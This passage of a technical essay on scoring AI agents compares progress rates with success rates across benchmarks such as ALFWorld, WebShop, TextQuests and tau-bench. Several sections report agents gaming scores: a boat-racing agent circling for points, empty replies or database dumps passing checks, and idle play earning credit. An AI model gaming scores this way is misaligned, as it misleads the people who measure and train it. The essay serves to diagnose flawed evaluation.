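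Scores are stable when the same model repeats the scoring. When a model scored 116 runs three times, the agreement was 0.905, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A second sample, drawn from 60 tasks, gave 0.937. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a model can make the same mistakes each time. When Qin and colleagues replaced the judge with Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models' rankings of the runs had a correlation of only 0.615, so scores from different judges are not interchangeable even when the checklist is the same.

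Two further tests check more directly whether the judge's answers are right. In the first, Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge stopped marking the item as met in 78% of cases and accepted the wrong evidence in the rest. In the second, people compared runs of the same task and said which was better. The checklist score agreed with 73% of their preferences, compared with 61% when the same model gave each run a single overall mark without a checklist.

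Letting the judge abstain is sensible, but it can inflate a score. A run with three yes answers, five abstentions and no negative answers scores 1, although the judge has confirmed only three of eight requirements. Qin and colleagues therefore report the share of items the judge decided next to the score. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, the judge abstained on 42% of items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, both runs received the same score.

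*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) starts from benchmarks that already have labels and turns each subgoal into a plain sentence called a grading note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 judges from the log whether the agent did what each note requires. The progress score is the share of notes the agent satisfied, as with hand-written subgoals of equal weight. One judge can then score airline bookings, shop orders and phone settings without a separate scoring program for each.

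Because the judge's answer about a note can vary, Chong and colleagues ask it about each note several times, take the majority answer, and record how often the answers differ. In one airline task they examined in detail, the judge's answers were fairly consistent for 18 of the agent's 20 runs and varied noticeably for the other two. Half of the runs scored 0.6, and 35% scored 0.4. The researchers traced the difficulty to one note, which required the agent to cancel a particular reservation.

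Majority voting removes some random variation, but it can hide how close the vote was. Suppose a task has five notes, four of which the agent clearly satisfied. If the judge accepts the fifth in three out of five readings, the run scores 1 by majority vote. If one of those three readings had gone the other way, the run would score 0.8. Averaging the readings instead gives 0.92, which at least shows that the judge was unsure.

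For ALFWorld, model-written subgoal lists offer little over a search pattern. The case for them is stronger in adventure games, where every game needs its own list and the human annotators made the most mistakes. Even there, a person can check an eight-item list against a walkthrough in a few minutes, and only needs to do so once per game.

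## What an average progress rate implies about finishing

An average progress rate of 50% can mean that an agent finished half of its tasks and made no progress on the rest, or that it got halfway through every task and finished none. To tell which is closer to the truth, readers need either the success rate or an assumption about how runs fail.

### A chain of subgoals

The simplest assumption is that one miss ends the run. Suppose a task has K subgoals of equal weight, which the agent has to meet in a fixed order. It meets each one with probability p, regardless of what came before, and the run stops at the first miss. To finish, the agent must meet all K subgoals:

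success rate = pᴷ

The progress rate is higher because a run keeps the credit for everything before the miss. The agent earns credit for the first subgoal with probability p, for the second with probability p², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of subgoals met, and dividing by K gives the expected progress:

expected progress = (p + p² + … + pᴷ) / K = p(1 − pᴷ) / (K(1 − p))

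The table shows what happens to an agent with p = 0.9 as tasks get longer.

| Subgoals (K) | Average number met | Progress rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 74% | 59% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 25 | 8.4 | 33% | 7% |
| 50 | 9.0 | 18% | 0.5% |

The average number of subgoals met never exceeds nine, however long the task is. Doubling the number of subgoals in a long task therefore roughly halves the progress rate, but it squares the success rate, which falls from 7% to 0.5% between the last two rows.

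The formulas can also convert a progress rate into a success rate. For a progress rate of 50%, the chain model gives a success rate of 30% with four subgoals, 25% with ten and 22% with 25, and the rate never drops below 20% however many subgoals there are. If the model is right, an agent with a progress rate of 50% finishes between a fifth and a third of its tasks.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies the same idea to time. The research organisation METR had measured how often agents finish 170 software and reasoning tasks, and how long people take to do them. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the length of task that it finishes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would finish a quarter of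 two-hour tasks and about 80% of 20-minute tasks.

Small differences in p matter a great deal on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a success rate of 50%, raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the number of steps from 34 to 69. On a task with ten subgoals, the same improvement would raise the progress rate only from 90% to 95%.

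### Where the chain model breaks down

Later subgoals are often harder than earlier ones. Suppose an agent meets the four subgoals of a task with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each given that it has met the ones before. It finishes 34% of its runs and has a progress rate of 71%. If the order were reversed, with the same probabilities, the agent would still finish 34% of its runs, because the product is the same, but its progress rate would be 40%. A task that starts with easy steps therefore produces a high progress rate even if few runs get past a hard step near the end.

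Agents can also recover from a miss. An agent with p = 0.9 that corrects half of its misses effectively has p = 0.95. With ten subgoals, this raises its success rate from 35% to 60% and its progress rate from 59% to 76%. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery on simulated business tasks in which agents use software tools. After failing a check on a goal, agents passed it within seven more checks 88% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73% on the largest.

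A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

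To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but errors in it still reduced their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, so a constant p may suit reasoning models better.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from other benchmarks. They estimate that about 48% of the ALFWorld failures and 33% of the WebShop failures follow a similar pattern, in which the agent repeats its earlier mistakes. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent might repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action. *Beyond pass@1* likewise notes that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", which violates the assumption that each subgoal is independent of the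 last.

Finally, tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's ten-subgoal tasks are so easy that p is 1, and p is 0.8 for the other half. The average p is still 0.9, but the agent finishes 55% of its runs instead of 35%, and its progress rate is 68% instead of 59%. Length also matters more for some kinds of work than for others. In *Beyond pass@1*, the average partial score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for jobs that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

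Differences between tasks have complicated the debate over METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the rate to change, and the fitted rate fell over the course of a task for every model. If so, an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the next.

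Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve can't settle the matter. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the runs that last longest are mostly on easy ones. The failure rate across all tasks can therefore appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the two explanations. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent finishes 55% of its runs. If every task had that chance of success, two runs of a task would both succeed 31% of the time. The actual figure is 51%, because the easy tasks always succeed. Zhao applied a more elaborate version of this comparison to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For five leading models in METR's older data release, the results suggest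 a rate that rises during a task. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the first hour of a long task is like a one-hour task, and METR's data isn't enough to confirm this.

Subgoal logs offer more direct evidence than a curve because they show where each run stopped. If 90 of 100 runs at the egg task pick up the egg and 45 go on to wash it, a run that has picked up the egg has about a 50% chance of washing it.

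### Separating finished runs from failed ones

If the success rate is available, readers can work out how far the failed runs got without assuming anything about chains. Let P be the progress rate, S the success rate and F the failed-run progress, which is the average progress rate over only the runs that did not complete the task. Suppose every finished run scores 1. Then a share S of the runs contributes a score of 1 each, and the remaining share, 1 − S, contributes F on average:

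P = S + (1 − S)F

Solving for F gives

F = (P − S) / (1 − S)

The four runs from the first section, which ended at 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, have P = 50% and S = 25%. The formula gives F = 33%, which is the average of the three failed runs. The same progress rate can come from very different agents:

| Progress rate (P) | Success rate (S) | Failed-run progress (F) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
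| 50% | 50% | 0% | Finishes half its tasks and does nothing on the rest |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | Finishes a quarter and does a third of each of the others |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Does half of every task and finishes none |

The best WebShop agent from 2022 had an average score of 62.4% and a success rate of 28.7%, so its failed runs met an average of 47% of the buyer's requirements.

Even without the success rate, a very high progress rate guarantees some finished tasks. If a task has K equal subgoals, a failed run misses at least one of them and loses at least 1/K of the score. It follows that

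S ≥ 1 − K(1 − P)

With four subgoals, a progress rate of 90% means the agent finished at least 60% of its runs. With ten subgoals, an agent with the same progress rate may have finished none, since every run could have missed exactly one subgoal. The success rate can't exceed the progress rate, because each finished run counts as 100% progress.

These formulas depend on how the benchmark defines success. If the subgoals describe melting ice on a stove, an agent that melts it on the kitchen counter can finish the task with a score of 0.4. If finished runs average A instead of 1, the first formula becomes P = SA + (1 − S)F. A run can also meet every item on a checklist but fail the official test. The formula for F still works then, but the guarantee of a minimum success rate does not, because a failed run can have a perfect score.

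Failed-run progress also provides a quick test of the chain model. In a chain, a run is more likely to stop at an early subgoal than at a later one because fewer runs reach the later one, so failed runs average less than 50% progress. With p = 0.9, F is 36% for ten subgoals and 28% for 25. If F is well above 50% in real results, a simple chain does not describe them.

### GPT-5 on the Infocom games

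In 2025 *TextQuests* published both progress rates and the number of finished games for 22 models. Without hints, none of them finished any of the 25 games. GPT-5 had the highest progress rate, 37.8%, and since all its runs failed, that is also its failed-run progress. With the games' official hint booklets in its prompt, GPT-5 reached 71.2% and finished five games, or 20%. Its failed-run progress was therefore

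F = (0.712 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.64

On average, GPT-5 got through 64% of the checkpoints in the 20 games it didn't finish.

This calculation assumes that a finished game scores 100%. *TextQuests* doesn't state this outright, but since every checkpoint is meant to be necessary, a player who finishes should have passed them all. A few wrongly labelled checkpoints would make little difference. If finished games scored only 90% on average, GPT-5's progress in failed runs would be 66.5% instead of 64%.

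The next table gives the results with hints for eight of the models.

| Model (2025, with hints) | Progress rate | Games finished (of 25) | Failed-run progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 5 | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 4 | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 3 | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.5% | 4 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.1% | 1 | 39.7% |
| Grok 3 | 41.9% | 2 | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.5% | 0 | 37.5% |
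| Qwen 3 Thinking | 29.8% | 1 | 26.9% |

Models with higher progress rates generally finished more games, but there are exceptions. Although GPT-4.1's progress rate was almost eight points higher than Qwen 3 Thinking's, GPT-4.1 finished no games and Qwen 3 Thinking finished one. With 25 games and one run per model, a difference of one game could easily be luck.

The larger pattern is harder to attribute to luck. With a progress rate of 71.2% and many checkpoints per game, the chain model predicts that GPT-5 would finish about half of the games, or 12, but it finished only five. Differences in difficulty between the games can't explain the gap, because they would raise the predicted number. A more likely explanation is that the later checkpoints were harder to reach, either because the puzzles were harder or because the run ended after 500 commands. Readers who take 71% to mean that GPT-5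 nearly finished these games would be too optimistic.

The average also doesn't show how progress varied across the 20 unfinished games. GPT-5 might have reached about 64% in all of them, or it might have nearly finished some and barely started others. A developer would need each game's score to know.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now. A forum post, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, offers one informal sign of improvement. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to finish a small dungeon game the poster had built. But the poster had adjusted the software around the model the night before, so the result may not be due entirely to the model.

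### Where failed runs stop in longer tasks

More recent evidence on how far failed runs get comes from agents that work with command lines and business software. The same arithmetic applies to them, although these are not text environments.

*FACET* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) generated about 6,000 command-line tasks with an average of 23 checks each. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89.4% of the checks but completed only 20.9% of its runs. Of the failed runs, 54% missed only one or two checks. Typically, the agent had produced the main file or finished most of the work but entered a wrong value or left out a secondary file.

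The formula gives a failed-run progress of about 87%. This figure is approximate because Shi and colleagues pooled the checks from all tasks, which gives more weight to tasks with more checks. It is still far above the 50% limit of the chain model, because an agent that gets one value wrong in a report can get everything else right, whereas an agent that can't find the egg can't go on to wash it.

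The checks are not independent here either. If the agent passed each check with probability 0.894 regardless of the others, it would pass all 23 in about 8% of runs. It actually passed all 23 in 21%, so the failures were concentrated in some of the runs. One underlying error can cause several checks to fail at once.

A single failed check may cover a critical requirement, so Shi and colleagues warn against concluding that more than half of the failed runs needed only a small correction. A wrong total in a report may take a minute to fix, or it may result from the agent misunderstanding the data.

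Liu and colleagues found failed runs that stopped much earlier. They tested five models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. They measured a task's size by counting the tokens (pieces of text) in the tool calls and replies of a successful reference run. The smallest tasks had up to about 64,000 tokens and the largest up to about a million. For each run, they recorded the share of local goals that held at the end and whether the whole task met all its requirements.

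The following table averages their results over the five models. It also gives the implied progress in failed runs, assuming that a successful task has met all its local goals.

| Size of task | Local goals completed | Whole tasks completed | Failed-run progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 90.4% | 75.5% | 61% |
| Largest | 46.8% | 22.3% | 31% |

On the largest tasks, agents failed more often and completed a smaller share of the work when they failed. Either change alone would have lowered the progress rate, so a reader who saw only the fall from 90.4% to 46.8% couldn't tell how much each contributed.

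Some results are more extreme than the averages. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals but completed none of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed none of the largest maintenance tasks, but it met only 4.6% of their local goals.

These two models also ranked differently by progress than by success on the largest tasks overall. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the local goals than Gemini 3.8 Flash (34.1% against 21.3%) but finished fewer of the tasks (1.9% against 8.1%).

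Nearly finishing also became a less reliable sign of success as the tasks grew. Among runs that completed at least 90% of their local goals, 95.3% of those on the smallest tasks succeeded, compared with 71.6% of those on the largest. This may be partly because 10% of a large task is more work than 10% of a small one. The whole task can also fail when the local results don't fit together, for example when an agent calculates a figure correctly from records that a later step doesn't accept.

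Many of the agents that failed on the largest tasks stopped too soon. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. On the largest tasks, 54% of these runs ended with less than a quarter of the local goals completed and more than half of the allowed tool calls unused, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. A larger allowance would not have helped those agents unless something also made them keep working.

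## Credit earned without getting closer to the goal

An agent can score progress points for conditions that held before it did anything, for moves that take it further from the goal, for products that only resemble the right one, and for standing still. The formulas so far count these points as completed work.

### Conditions that hold at the start

The matching score for the PDDL games counts a goal condition as met even if the agent did nothing to meet it. In the two-block example from Ma and colleagues, both blocks are on the table, and the goal requires block B to be there. If a puzzle starts in this state, the agent has half the credit before its first command.

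The paper's text sets the progress rate to 0 at the start, but its formula takes the highest matching score over all states, including the first, which gives 0.5 in this case. The difference hardly matters once the agent acts. Even if the scoring program ignores the first state and the agent's first command changes nothing because of a typing error, block B is still on the table, so the next state scores 0.5. To avoid giving this credit, the program would have to subtract the starting score or leave out the conditions that hold at the start.

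The published results suggest that starting conditions added little to scores on the PDDL games. A run's score is the highest it has reached so far, so if the program counts the first state, no run can score below its starting value and no model's average can be below the average starting score. Llama2-13b had the lowest progress rate of the 19 models on these games, at 4.1%, so starting conditions can have added at most about four points to any model's average. A few individual puzzles may still have started half solved.

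The limit is much looser for tasks where agents edit to-do lists and spreadsheets. Six models completed none of these 40 tasks, yet their progress rates ranged from 26.9% to 38.6%. Some of that may be real work, but a spreadsheet task starts with a partly filled sheet and is scored by the share of cells that match the finished one. In the sample run where one profit figure raised the progress rate from 0.47 to 0.49, the agent was on its seventh step. If each of the first six steps had also added one correct cell, the sheet would have started at about 0.35.

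Sometimes an agent has to undo a goal condition that was already met at the start to make progress. Suppose a tyre-changing puzzle has four goal conditions, one of which is that the wrench is in the boot, where it already is. The run starts at 0.25. The agent then takes out the wrench and meets one of the other three conditions. Because the wrench is no longer in the boot, the agent's best score stays at the 0.25 it was given at the start and doesn't reflect this first real progress.

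### Moves that raise the score and lengthen the solution

The matching score can also rise while the agent gets further from the goal. A standard example from planning research is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

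| Moves made so far | Matching score | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| C to the table | 0 | 2 |
| C to the table, B onto C | 0.5 | 1 |
| C to the table, A onto B | 0.5 | 3 |
| B onto C, with C still on A | 0.5 | 4 |

An agent that starts by stacking B on C immediately meets one of the two goal conditions, but it also leaves A under both other blocks. It then has to take B off again, move C to the table and build the tower from the bottom. The correct first move, putting C on the table, earns nothing. If agents ran out of steps after one move, one that stacked B on C would score 0.5 despite having made the puzzle harder, while one that moved C to the table would score 0 despite being on the shortest route.

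An agent with steps to spare can recover from the mistake. The detour lengthens the solution from three moves to five. Each move takes two commands, one to lift the block and one to put it down, so the agent needs ten commands, well within the limit of 30 that Ma and colleagues set. The success rate may therefore be unaffected. Unfinished runs are hard to compare, though, because a score of 0.5 can mean that the agent is one, three or four moves from the goal.

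A milder version can occur in the cocktail puzzles. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent can save steps by using a different container for each drink instead of repeatedly cleaning the same one. Two agents that have mixed the first of two drinks have the same score, even if one has a clean container ready and the other has to wash one first.

An evaluator could avoid this by counting the moves that remain. For a small puzzle, a planning program can find the shortest solution from any state, and the score can be the share of the original distance the agent has covered. The correct first move in the Sussman puzzle would earn a third of the credit, and stacking B on C first would earn none. But the calculation gets much harder as puzzles grow.

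### Products that resemble the right one

WebShop's scoring rule gives credit for similarity to the product the buyer wanted. Yao and colleagues define the score of a purchase as

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + p) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options in the buyer's request, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the product the agent bought. p is 1 if the price is within the buyer's limit and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of requirements that the product meets. The request for sneakers has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (black and blue) and a price limit, so each requirement is worth 0.25. A white sneaker that is neither waterproof nor soft-soled still scores 0.25 if it costs less than 90 dollars.

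The factor r_type is meant to lower the score when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which can both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. *ExpeL* (2023), a paper on agents that learn from experience, lists the values of this factor. They depend on how closely the text of the purchased product matches that of the target product:

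- with no match at all, the factor is 0
- with a match below 0.1, it is 0.1
- with a match from 0.1 to 0.2, it is 0.5, or 1 if the products share a category or search query
- with a match above 0.2, it is 1

A fairly weak resemblance is enough for the full factor.

Yao and colleagues also tested a simple rule that shows how much credit an agent can earn with very little work. The rule pastes the buyer's whole request into the search box and buys the first result, without choosing a colour or size. It averaged 45.6 out of 100, although it met every requirement in only 9.6% of runs. Human experts averaged 82.1 and met every requirement in 59.6% of runs.

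This rule has a higher average score than some far more capable agents. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents, lists earlier WebShop results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They averaged 31.8 and 42.5, but met every requirement in 23.7% and 35.9% of runs, more than twice as often as the rule. The comparison is rough because the results come from different experiments. The rule probably has a higher average because it always buys something, while a run without a purchase scores 0. GPT-4o's failed runs averaged only about 11, which suggests that many of them ended with no purchase or a very poor one.

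The version of WebShop that Ma and colleagues use gives credit even without a purchase, because it also scores the search results and the product page. As a result, strong and weak models score about the same on failed runs. The next table compares WebShop with ALFWorld, using the formula for failed-run progress from the previous section.

| Model (2024 results) | WebShop progress rate | WebShop success rate | Failed-run progress, WebShop | Failed-run progress, ALFWorld |
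|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 39.0% | 61% | 39% |
| Lemur-70b | 71.8% | 11.6% | 68% | 10% |
| Llama2-13b | 63.5% | 10.8% | 59% | 8% |
| Llama2-70b | 53.6% | 13.1% | 47% | 11% |

GPT-4 completed more than three times as many purchases as Llama2-13b, but their failed runs scored almost the same. Of the 19 models, 17 had progress rates between 59% and 68% on failed runs. Lemur-70b had the highest rate on failed runs but one of the lowest success rates.

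This could be partly because the models failed on different requests. GPT-4's failures were probably on harder ones, while Llama2-13b also failed on easy ones, where a near match is easier to find. But the same is true of ALFWorld, where GPT-4's failed runs still got much further than those of the other three models. A more likely reason is that WebShop's search engine finds many of the near matches itself, so an agent that enters a sensible search has already earned a large part of the credit that a typical failed run earns.

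This also affects the overall averages. Llama2-13b's progress rate averaged 18.9% over all nine environments. WebShop contributed 7.1 of those percentage points, more than a third, although the model failed 89% of its WebShop runs.

### Conditions met by doing nothing

Some goals include things that the agent must avoid, which it can often do by doing very little. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in League of Legends, a battle game that the agents played through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. One task was to reach level 5 with at most one death. In one run, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash spent almost all of its 100 turns on right-clicks. After more than six minutes, it was near its own base and still at level 1. The run scored 50% because the agent had not died.

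Yu sorted the tasks' 82 conditions into three types and counted how often the agents met each type. Every model played every task at three levels of reasoning effort, so the totals cover nine sets of runs.

| Type of condition | Examples | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve something | Reach a level, buy an item, kill an opponent | 25% |
| Avoid something | Stay under a number of deaths, leave an ability unlearned | 45% |
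| Preserve something | Stay alive, keep half of the champion's mana | 85% |

Conditions of the last two types made up 41% of all the conditions the agents met. They are reasonable parts of a task, since a player who wins a fight but dies twice has not done what the instructions asked. But meeting them is, on its own, only weak evidence that an agent can play the game.

DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash completed the fewest tasks but met the most conditions that require an agent to avoid something. It met nine of these 13 conditions at every setting, while GPT-6 Astra met four or five. The difference is clearest in the five combat tasks that require the agent to kill an opponent. No agent did so, but DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored up to 50% for staying within the limit on deaths, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0 in every run. Those two models may have lost this credit because they sought out fights.

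An agent that met every condition about avoiding or preserving something, and no others, would score about 20% on average. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored 22.2%, 20.0% and 18.1% at its three settings. A reader who saw only these numbers might think the model had done about a fifth of the work.

Success rates can also include unearned credit. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customers' requests to airlines and shops. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes. Such an agent passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

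Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could also pass 2% of the airline tasks by printing the entire database, because the scoring program for those tasks only checked whether the expected text appeared somewhere in the reply. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, written for people who build such tests, recommends making the target state complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it. It also recommends checking irrelevant parts of the state for changes the agent should not have made.

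### Correcting for the floor score

A floor score is what an agent that does nothing, or acts at random, would receive. An evaluator who knows the floor can rescale the results:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

An agent at the floor then gets 0, and a perfect agent still gets 1. In the two-block puzzle that starts at 0.5, an agent that changes nothing gets a corrected score of 0. If a puzzle has six conditions and two are met at the start, an agent that ends with four met has a raw score of 0.67 and a corrected score of 0.5, because it met two of the four remaining conditions.

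The next table applies the correction to three of Yu's results, with a floor of 20.2%. This floor is an estimate because it comes from the list of conditions rather than from a run by an idle agent. In an actual run, an idle agent might be killed or removed for inactivity.

| Agent (reasoning effort) | Subgoal score | Corrected score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 40.3% | 25% | 25.0% |
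| GPT-6.1 Sol (low) | 32.1% | 15% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash (medium) | 20.0% | 0% | 2.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's raw score was about twice that of DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash. After the correction, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash shows no progress beyond what an agent would earn by doing nothing. But the correction understates GPT-6 Astra's progress. It subtracts the credit for avoiding things even from agents that did not earn it, and GPT-6 Astra met only five of the 13 conditions of that type. Comparing only the conditions that required agents to achieve something avoids this problem. GPT-6 Astra met 40% of them and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash met 8%.

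The same problem can produce negative scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of 50 τ-bench airline tasks, GPT-5 completed 30% and o3 completed 20%. With a floor of 38%, their corrected scores are 26%, −13% and −29%.

An agent with a negative score may still be useful. If 19 of the 50 tasks are impossible, an agent could complete 15 of the 31 possible ones and fail all the impossible ones by trying to grant the request. It would score 30%, the same as GPT-5. An airline would have good reason to worry about an agent that changes non-refundable tickets, but this agent would also have helped 15 customers, while an idle agent would have helped none. Separate success rates for possible and impossible tasks would show this difference, which the corrected score hides.

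Evaluators also have to decide what counts as minimal effort. An agent that does nothing in WebShop gets 0, and using that as the floor leaves scores unchanged. If the floor is the 45.6 points for buying the first search result, the best agent from 2022 falls from 62.4 to 31, and the human experts fall from 82.1 to 67. Both corrected scores are much closer to the success rates of 28.7% and 59.6%. The choice matters less in adventure games, because the random agent that Hausknecht and colleagues ran on 32 Jericho games got only 1.8% of the points.

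When floors differ between tasks, evaluators should correct each task's score before averaging. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on two tasks, one with a floor of 0.5 and one with a floor of 0. Its corrected scores are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Correcting the average score with the average floor would instead give 0.33.

The correction can't remove credit for moves in the wrong direction. The Sussman puzzle starts with a score of 0, so an idle agent's floor is also 0, and the correction leaves an agent that buries block A with its full 0.5.

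### Agents trained on partial credit

In an evaluation, unearned credit makes an agent look better than it is. It does more damage when researchers also use the score to train agents, because the agents learn to do whatever earns the credit.

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

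In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain form of extra reward avoids this problem. The designer gives every state of the game a number, called its potential, for how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential, and γ is a number up to 1. The lower γ is, the less later rewards count. If γ is 1, the agent's added reward is the change in potential, which is negative when the potential falls. By the theorem, whatever behaviour was best under the original reward is still best after adding F.

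The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. An agent that returns to an earlier state also returns to that state's potential, so its gains and losses cancel. In the Sussman puzzle, if the matching score is the potential, stacking B on C earns 0.5 and taking it off again loses 0.5. The misleading reward may slow learning, but it can't make the longer route the best one.

For this to work in a task that ends, the reward must also subtract any remaining potential when the run stops. Under a progress rate, however, a failed run keeps its partial credit. Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. The cautious plan always reaches 0.75 and never finishes the task. The bold plan finishes half the time and otherwise stops at 0.25, so it averages 0.625. An agent trained only to maximize its progress rate will choose the cautious plan. A bonus for finishing would change its choice if it were above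 0.25.

The highest-so-far rule prevents the agent from collecting the same credit twice. If training rewards only new best scores, circling in the lagoon earns nothing after the first round. But the agent keeps its credit at the end, so it may still prefer the cautious plan.

Researchers have strong reasons to use partial credit in training despite these risks. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, early in its training on long tasks, and 96.5% of the runs failed. Their training method compares several runs of the same task, and in 85.6% of these groups no run succeeded. The model would have learned nothing from those groups if it had been rewarded only for success. Yet human annotators and a language model examined the failed runs and found that 72.2% of the actions gave useful information, for example because they were valid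 or moved the task forward.

Zhang and colleagues reward individual steps in ALFWorld and WebShop. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task. Some conditions cover finding relevant information or completing a required operation, while others describe invalid commands, for which the agent loses points. The reward for a step has two parts. The agent earns the basic part every time a step meets a condition, and the other part only the first time that condition is met. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much each part counts.

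The basic part could in principle lead to behaviour like the boat's. If seeing the egg earns a reward, an agent could walk away from the fridge and come back to see it again. Zhang and colleagues recognize that the basic part may reward the same condition repeatedly, and they added the other part to give more weight to new progress. They also keep the reward for completing the whole task, which encourages the agent to move on. But when every run in a group fails, the completion reward has no effect, and the step rewards become the main signal. Errors in the list of conditions therefore matter most early in training, when the model almost never succeeds.

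The results suggest that the step rewards help overall. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average WebShop score was 6.0% to 12.6% higher than with the competing methods. That average includes partial credit for imperfect purchases, so it doesn't directly measure how many more requests the agent fulfilled.

Chen and colleagues instead give a step credit according to how well runs went after it. Fixed rules summarize what the agent has already done and what kind of action it takes next, so that picking up a target egg and picking up a target potato can count as the same kind of step. The method then compares the later rewards of runs that took different actions at the same stage, so nobody has to decide in advance that seeing an egg is worth a quarter of the task. If looking at the egg again doesn't lead to better results, it should earn no advantage over other actions. However, the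 method needs runs with different outcomes, which are scarce in the early training that Zhang and colleagues describe.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this method reached a 74.0% success rate on WebShop, compared with 56.8% for GRPO, a common training method that gives every action in a run the same credit. The gap in average score was smaller, at 87.4 compared with 75.8. The difference between GiGPO and HGPO, two other training methods in the comparison, was even less visible in the average scores, which include partial credit. They scored 85.0 and 85.6, but GiGPO's agent met every requirement in 66.5% of runs and HGPO's in 71.5%. HGPO's success rate varied by about four points between training runs, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

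## Progress that is later lost, and harm that is not counted

Under the highest-so-far rule, an agent's progress rate never falls. This avoids penalizing an agent for a necessary step back, as in the tower puzzle, but it also means that an agent that completes four fifths of a task and then ruins its work still has a progress rate of 0.8.

### One plant, three scores

In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to grow a plant from seed. It puts soil and a seed in a flower pot and waters the plant regularly as it develops. If the agent neglects the watering, the plant dies. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to five conditions:

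- the pot contains soil
- a living seed or plant is in the soil
- the plant is at least a seedling
- the plant is at least a juvenile
- the plant is an adult

All five can hold at once, so a scoring program can check them at any moment, including the end of the run.

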